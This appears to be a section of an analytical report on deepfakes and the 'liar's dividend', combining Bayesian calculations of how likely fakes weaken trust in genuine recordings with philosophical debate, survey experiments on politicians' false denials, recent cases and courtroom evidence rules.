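Suppose a voter thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain politician insulted a crowd of supporters, and then sees a video of it. If such a video would exist half the time when the insult happened and one time in 1,000 when it did not, the video is 500 times as likely to exist if the insult happened, and the voter should be about 83% sure that it did. If cheap AI video tools raise the chance of a fake to one in 20, the video is only 10 times as likely to exist if the insult happened, and a voter who sees the same video should be only about 9% sure.

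The chance of a fake in this formula is different from the share of all videos that are machine-made. Thousands of AI-generated cat videos do not make it more likely that someone has faked a particular politician's speech, although they may make viewers think so. Harris considers whether the damage comes from the fakes that exist or from people's ability to make them, and finds problems with both answers. Counting existing fakes overlooks a case in which a politician's rivals were about to fake a slur and stopped only because a genuine video turned up. The ability to fake cannot be enough to destroy trust, because people have long been able to edit photographs convincingly and still learn from them. It also can't explain why a video of a politician using a slur deserves more doubt than one of the same politician saying a platitude, which is just as easy to fake.

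Harris concludes that the danger depends on how likely convincing, relevant fakes are to exist in a given setting. That likelihood depends on motive as well as technology. A damaging clip of a politician released the week before an election deserves more suspicion than the same politician's holiday greeting.

Doubts about recordings could also affect what people say when nobody is filming. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini argues that we can reasonably trust what others tell us partly because they know a recording might contradict them. People who expect they can dismiss any recording have less reason to tell the truth.

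### Whether people ever trusted recordings alone

Rini assumes that, before deepfakes, viewers could learn from a video much as they learn from seeing something themselves, without relying on anyone's honesty. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, disputes this. People who read a thermometer rely on those who designed and maintained it, even if they never think about those people. Likewise, people who watch a news video rely on camera operators, editors and publishers, and on their norms for punishing those who fake. Habgood-Coote cites the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who points out that digital editing made photographs easy to manipulate but did not destroy trust in news photography, because newsrooms punish manipulation.

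History supports this reply. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of supposed spirits, the *New York World* asked who could trust a photograph from then on. Two years later, the Paris photographer Eugène Appert staged scenes of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government. He photographed actors, replaced their heads with those of real Communards, and sold the pictures with dates and lists of names. American newspapers also routinely altered pictures in the late 1800s. Habgood-Coote, drawing on the historian Andie Tucher, describes how news photographers later built a professional identity around accuracy and began to use "faker" as an insult. Newspaper pictures became more trustworthy because photographers changed their conduct, without any detection technology.

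Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, replies to Fallis more directly, arguing that deepfakes may increase the number of false positives while the threat to knowledge remains negligible. The formula allows for this, since the voter's confidence would fall from 83% to 72% if the chance of a fake only doubled, from one in 1,000 to one in 500. The size of the effect depends on how much more likely deepfakes make a relevant fake, which neither philosopher measured.

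These replies are compatible with Fallis's formula, because professional norms help keep the chance of a fake low. They are less reassuring about a clip in a feed with no sign of who filmed it. Part of Habgood-Coote's case is also out of date. In early 2023 it was fair to describe most deepfakes as crude and good ones as hard to make, but by 2025 most of the synthetic faces in Kramer's experiment passed as real.

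### How a denial works

People who call a recording fake can argue either that the event was unlikely to begin with or that a fake was likely. If a politician persuades a voter that the chance of a fake was one in 200 rather than one in 1,000, the voter's confidence in the video falls from 83% to 50%, even though nobody has examined it.

A denial is weak evidence that a recording is fake, because guilty people also deny things. Suppose 90% of people shown in a fake would call it a fake, and so would 60% of people shown in a genuine recording. On hearing a denial, the voter's confidence that the recording is genuine should fall from 83% to 77%. If guilty people denied as often as innocent ones, the denial should change nothing. False denials therefore make true ones less convincing, which harms the people shown in actual fakes.

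Viewers who change their minds much more than this may be giving the denial too much weight. Or they may be responding to its reminder of how easy faking has become, as participants responded to warnings in Ternovski's experiments.

Independent recordings can restore the lost confidence. If each has a ratio of only 10, one recording leaves the voter 9% sure, two raise that to 50%, and three to 91%. Copies of the same clip count as one recording, and a forger can generate several camera angles, so the recordings need to come from people who are unlikely to be working together.

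A careful source can provide as much evidence as several witnesses. Suppose a news organisation would publish 90% of the genuine recordings it received of such an event and 2% of the fakes. Publication then multiplies the odds that a recording is genuine by 45, which raises the voter's estimate from 9% back to 82%. A signed record of the recording's origin works in the same way, provided it is still intact when the recording reaches the viewer.

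### Experiments on politicians' denials

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) provides the main evidence on whether false denials help the people who make them. It reports five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. The researchers invented the politicians' responses and told participants so at the end.

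In four of the experiments, some participants saw no response, while others saw the politician falsely claim that the story was misinformation or that the video was a deepfake. In one version of the claim, the politician suggested that it is hard to know what is true these days. In the other, the politician blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

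Two of the experiments used both text and video. The table shows how much each claim raised support compared with no response, in standard deviations.

| Fieldwork | Text, appeal to uncertainty | Text, attack on opponents | Video, appeal to uncertainty | Video, attack on opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 | Not significant | Not significant |
| November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 | Not significant | 0.14 |

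Political psychologists consider an effect size of 0.2 medium. In the February 2021 experiment, about 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who saw a response falsely calling the story misinformation.

False claims therefore worked against written reports but mostly failed against video. Fallis's account suggests that this is because anyone can write a false report, whereas in 2021 most viewers probably thought a convincing video was hard to fake. But the claim against video was also bolder, because the politician had to allege that someone had manufactured a deepfake rather than just deny the story. The difference between text and video was only just statistically significant in the first experiment.

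The evidence is weaker that the claims worked by changing what people believed. In a November 2022 experiment with text reports, researchers asked participants whether the politician had really made the remark. About 44% of people who saw no response said yes, compared with 36% after the appeal to uncertainty and 35% after the attack on opponents. Disbelief was only slightly higher among those who saw a denial, at 28–29% compared with 25%. The share giving the neutral answer rose more, from 31% to 36–38%, so the denials seem to have produced more doubt than disbelief.

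Three earlier tests with a vaguer question found no significant change in belief, although support usually rose. Schiff and colleagues suggest that a claim of misinformation may also improve people's opinion of the politician, for example by showing a willingness to challenge the media. If so, part of the dividend may come from people who accept that the recording is real and still reward the politician for attacking it.

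Another experiment, in October 2021, compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The appeal to uncertainty earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. It also earned slightly more than the plain denial, but that difference was not statistically significant. Politicians may therefore gain little more from talk of fakes than from a plain denial, which they could always make.

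Schiff and colleagues finished their fieldwork in the month ChatGPT appeared, before realistic AI video was widely available. No published replication seems to have tested denials of video since. This gap is serious because viewers' belief that video was hard to fake may be why most denials of video failed in their study. If people now regard video as they regarded written reports in 2021, calling a damaging video AI-made should work about as well as denying a written report did then. But people may also have heard the excuse often enough to discount it.

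### Cases from 2025 and 2026

On 2 September 2025, a reporter asked President Donald Trump about a video that appeared to show a black bag coming out of an upstairs White House window. Free Malaysia Today's *Not my bag* (2025) reports that Trump called it "probably AI-generated" and then asked the reporter to show it to him. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) adds that he doubted the video because, he said, the windows are heavy and sealed shut. But hours earlier, the White House press office had told news organisations that the video was real and showed a contractor doing maintenance.

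The press office's account implies that the footage was genuine. Trump used both kinds of argument, saying that the windows could not open, which would make the event impossible, and that AI could fake such a scene. The case is a doubtful example of the liar's dividend because the footage showed nothing damaging and Trump had little to gain by denying it. But Trump did point out the wider use of the excuse, in a remark quoted by the Durango Herald: "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI."

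People can also dismiss genuine footage when nobody in it has denied anything. In September 2026, X users attached a correction, called a community note, to a post, saying that its video of the actor Mel Gibson was fake. In the video, Gibson criticised California governor Gavin Newsom and Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass. Lead Stories' *Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake* (2026) reports that the recording was genuine and dated from summer 2025. The fact-checkers ran it through six detection tools, which all classified the footage of Gibson as real. They also found that news organisations had covered his remarks. That coverage is better evidence than the tools' agreement, because the tools may all make the same errors.

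Other disputes have no clear answer. Schiff and colleagues describe two older cases in which people disagreed about whether a video was authentic or a deepfake. One video allegedly showed a Malaysian deputy minister in a sex scandal, and the other a Brazilian governor.

Well-known cases like these can't show how often false denials succeed. Journalists can report that a denial is false only once they have good evidence that the recording is genuine, and by then the denial has at least partly failed. The cases where false denials worked best would look like unresolved disputes or exposed fakes.

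### Recordings in court

A court must decide even when it cannot be sure whether a recording is genuine. In one of the first such cases, a California court rejected a video that purported to show a real witness and penalised the party that had submitted it. In this case, the accusation that AI had generated the video was correct. *Can You Trust What You See* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) mentions the case in a study of the photographs that people submit in everyday disputes, such as pictures of damaged cars or spoiled food.

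In one study, 136 people without forensic training each viewed 10 real photographs and 10 AI-generated ones. When the 5% of answers that were "unsure" are excluded, participants wrongly rejected 35.8% of the real photographs and missed 34.6% of the AI-generated ones. By the formulas used throughout this report, these rates give a d′ of about 0.76 and a threshold very close to neutral. They did no better than chance with images from the two strongest generators.

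Mistakes depended heavily on what the picture showed. People rejected 51.3% of genuine pictures of receipts but only 27.5% of genuine pictures of defective products. An honest customer with a photograph of a receipt could therefore face more suspicion than an equally honest one with a photograph of a broken appliance.

Tan and colleagues gave the same images to four AI models, which never rejected a real photograph but missed more than half of the synthetic ones on average. They missed 94% of the images from the strongest generator. The models' errors were strongly correlated, so asking all four is much less useful than asking four independent experts.

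Suppose 5% of the pictures submitted to a tribunal are synthetic and the error rates stay the same. Only about 9% of the pictures that lay judges flagged as synthetic would be synthetic. For the models, the figure would be roughly 60%, even if their true false-alarm rate were 1.5%, about the highest rate compatible with no errors on 200 real photographs. But a verdict of "real" from either lay judges or models is weak evidence. It should raise the odds that a picture is genuine by a factor of less than two, far smaller than the fifty-fold drop that common fakes caused in the voter example.

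In court, whether a genuine recording is believed depends on legal rules as much as on people's ability to spot a fake. Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party who offers a recording must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party says it is. A witness who was there can often provide this. Once the recording is admitted, the other side can still argue to the jury that it is fake.

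In 2025 the federal advisory committee on evidence rules discussed a two-step draft addition to the rule but did not adopt it. The party challenging a recording would first have to show that a jury could reasonably find that AI had fabricated it. Only then would the party offering the recording have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. The first step protects honest parties from the liar's dividend, because a bare claim that "this could be AI" would not make them pay for further proof. It also makes it harder for someone who cannot afford an expert to challenge a recording that really is fake.

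Tan and colleagues propose treating all visual evidence as open to challenge and checking it with a combination of trained human reviewers, AI screening and provenance records. That would catch more fakes than relying on untrained people. But it would also let the richer party challenge every picture, so the proposal needs something like the draft rule's first step.

### Why some denials succeed

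A viewer might accept a false denial because fakes have become common, because of party loyalty, or because nobody trustworthy has checked the recording. Each of these enters the calculation separately. The table applies the calculation to the video of the politician's insult, for three voters who held different opinions of the politician beforehand. The last column is for the case where all three trust the news organisation described earlier.

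| Voter | Chance of the insult, before the video | After the video, fakes rare | After the video, fakes common | Fakes common, trusted outlet publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 0.2% | 50% | 2% | 47% |
| Undecided | 1% | 83% | 9% | 82% |
| Opponent | 5% | 96% | 34% | 96% |

The supporter and the opponent disagree about the same video in every column, although both reason perfectly. Some of what looks like partisan bias may therefore come from differences in what people already believed. Real voters may also be biased, and both prior beliefs and bias may have led people in the political-image study to reject authentic images that conflicted with their views.

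The experiments by Schiff and colleagues suggest that party loyalty helps a denial work but isn't necessary. When politicians attacked their opponents over a written report, support rose by 0.28 standard deviations among people from the politician's own party and by 0.17 among people from the other party. If loyalty were the whole explanation, the increase in the other party should have been close to zero.

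A rising share of machine output can't fully explain why false denials work, because false denials of written reports already worked in early 2021. There is only weak evidence that growing awareness of deepfakes helped denials of video. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022, and over the same period denials that attacked opponents began to work against video. But if awareness had made the difference, appeals to uncertainty should have gained at least as much, and they still had no significant effect. The later experiment also took place just after the midterm elections and used a different recruitment service, either of which could explain the change.

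Checking seems to matter more, though the direct evidence is thin. In one of the 2021 experiments, the appeal to uncertainty raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, and the gain disappeared when a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim followed. The gain was only borderline significant, so there was little for the fact-check to remove. Sorell (2022) argues in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* that a fake's technical quality does not necessarily determine whether people believe it. The same may be true of denials, since participants in these experiments had no technical evidence that anything was fake.

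Most plausibly, weak verification creates an opportunity for false denials, and the expectation of fakes makes them sound reasonable. Both problems can get worse as machine output spreads, because there is more to check and people are more familiar with the excuse. Party loyalty affects whose denials people accept and whose checks they trust. The last column of the table does not apply to a supporter who considers the news organisation dishonest, so that supporter stays at 2%.

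Timing may matter too. Participants in the experiments saw the scandal and the denial within minutes of each other, and the fact-check straight afterwards. Outside the laboratory, someone can deny a recording in seconds, but checking it may take days. In the White House case, the confirmation came before the denial because the press office knew what the contractor had been doing. For a clip filmed by a stranger, there may be nobody who can confirm it that quickly.
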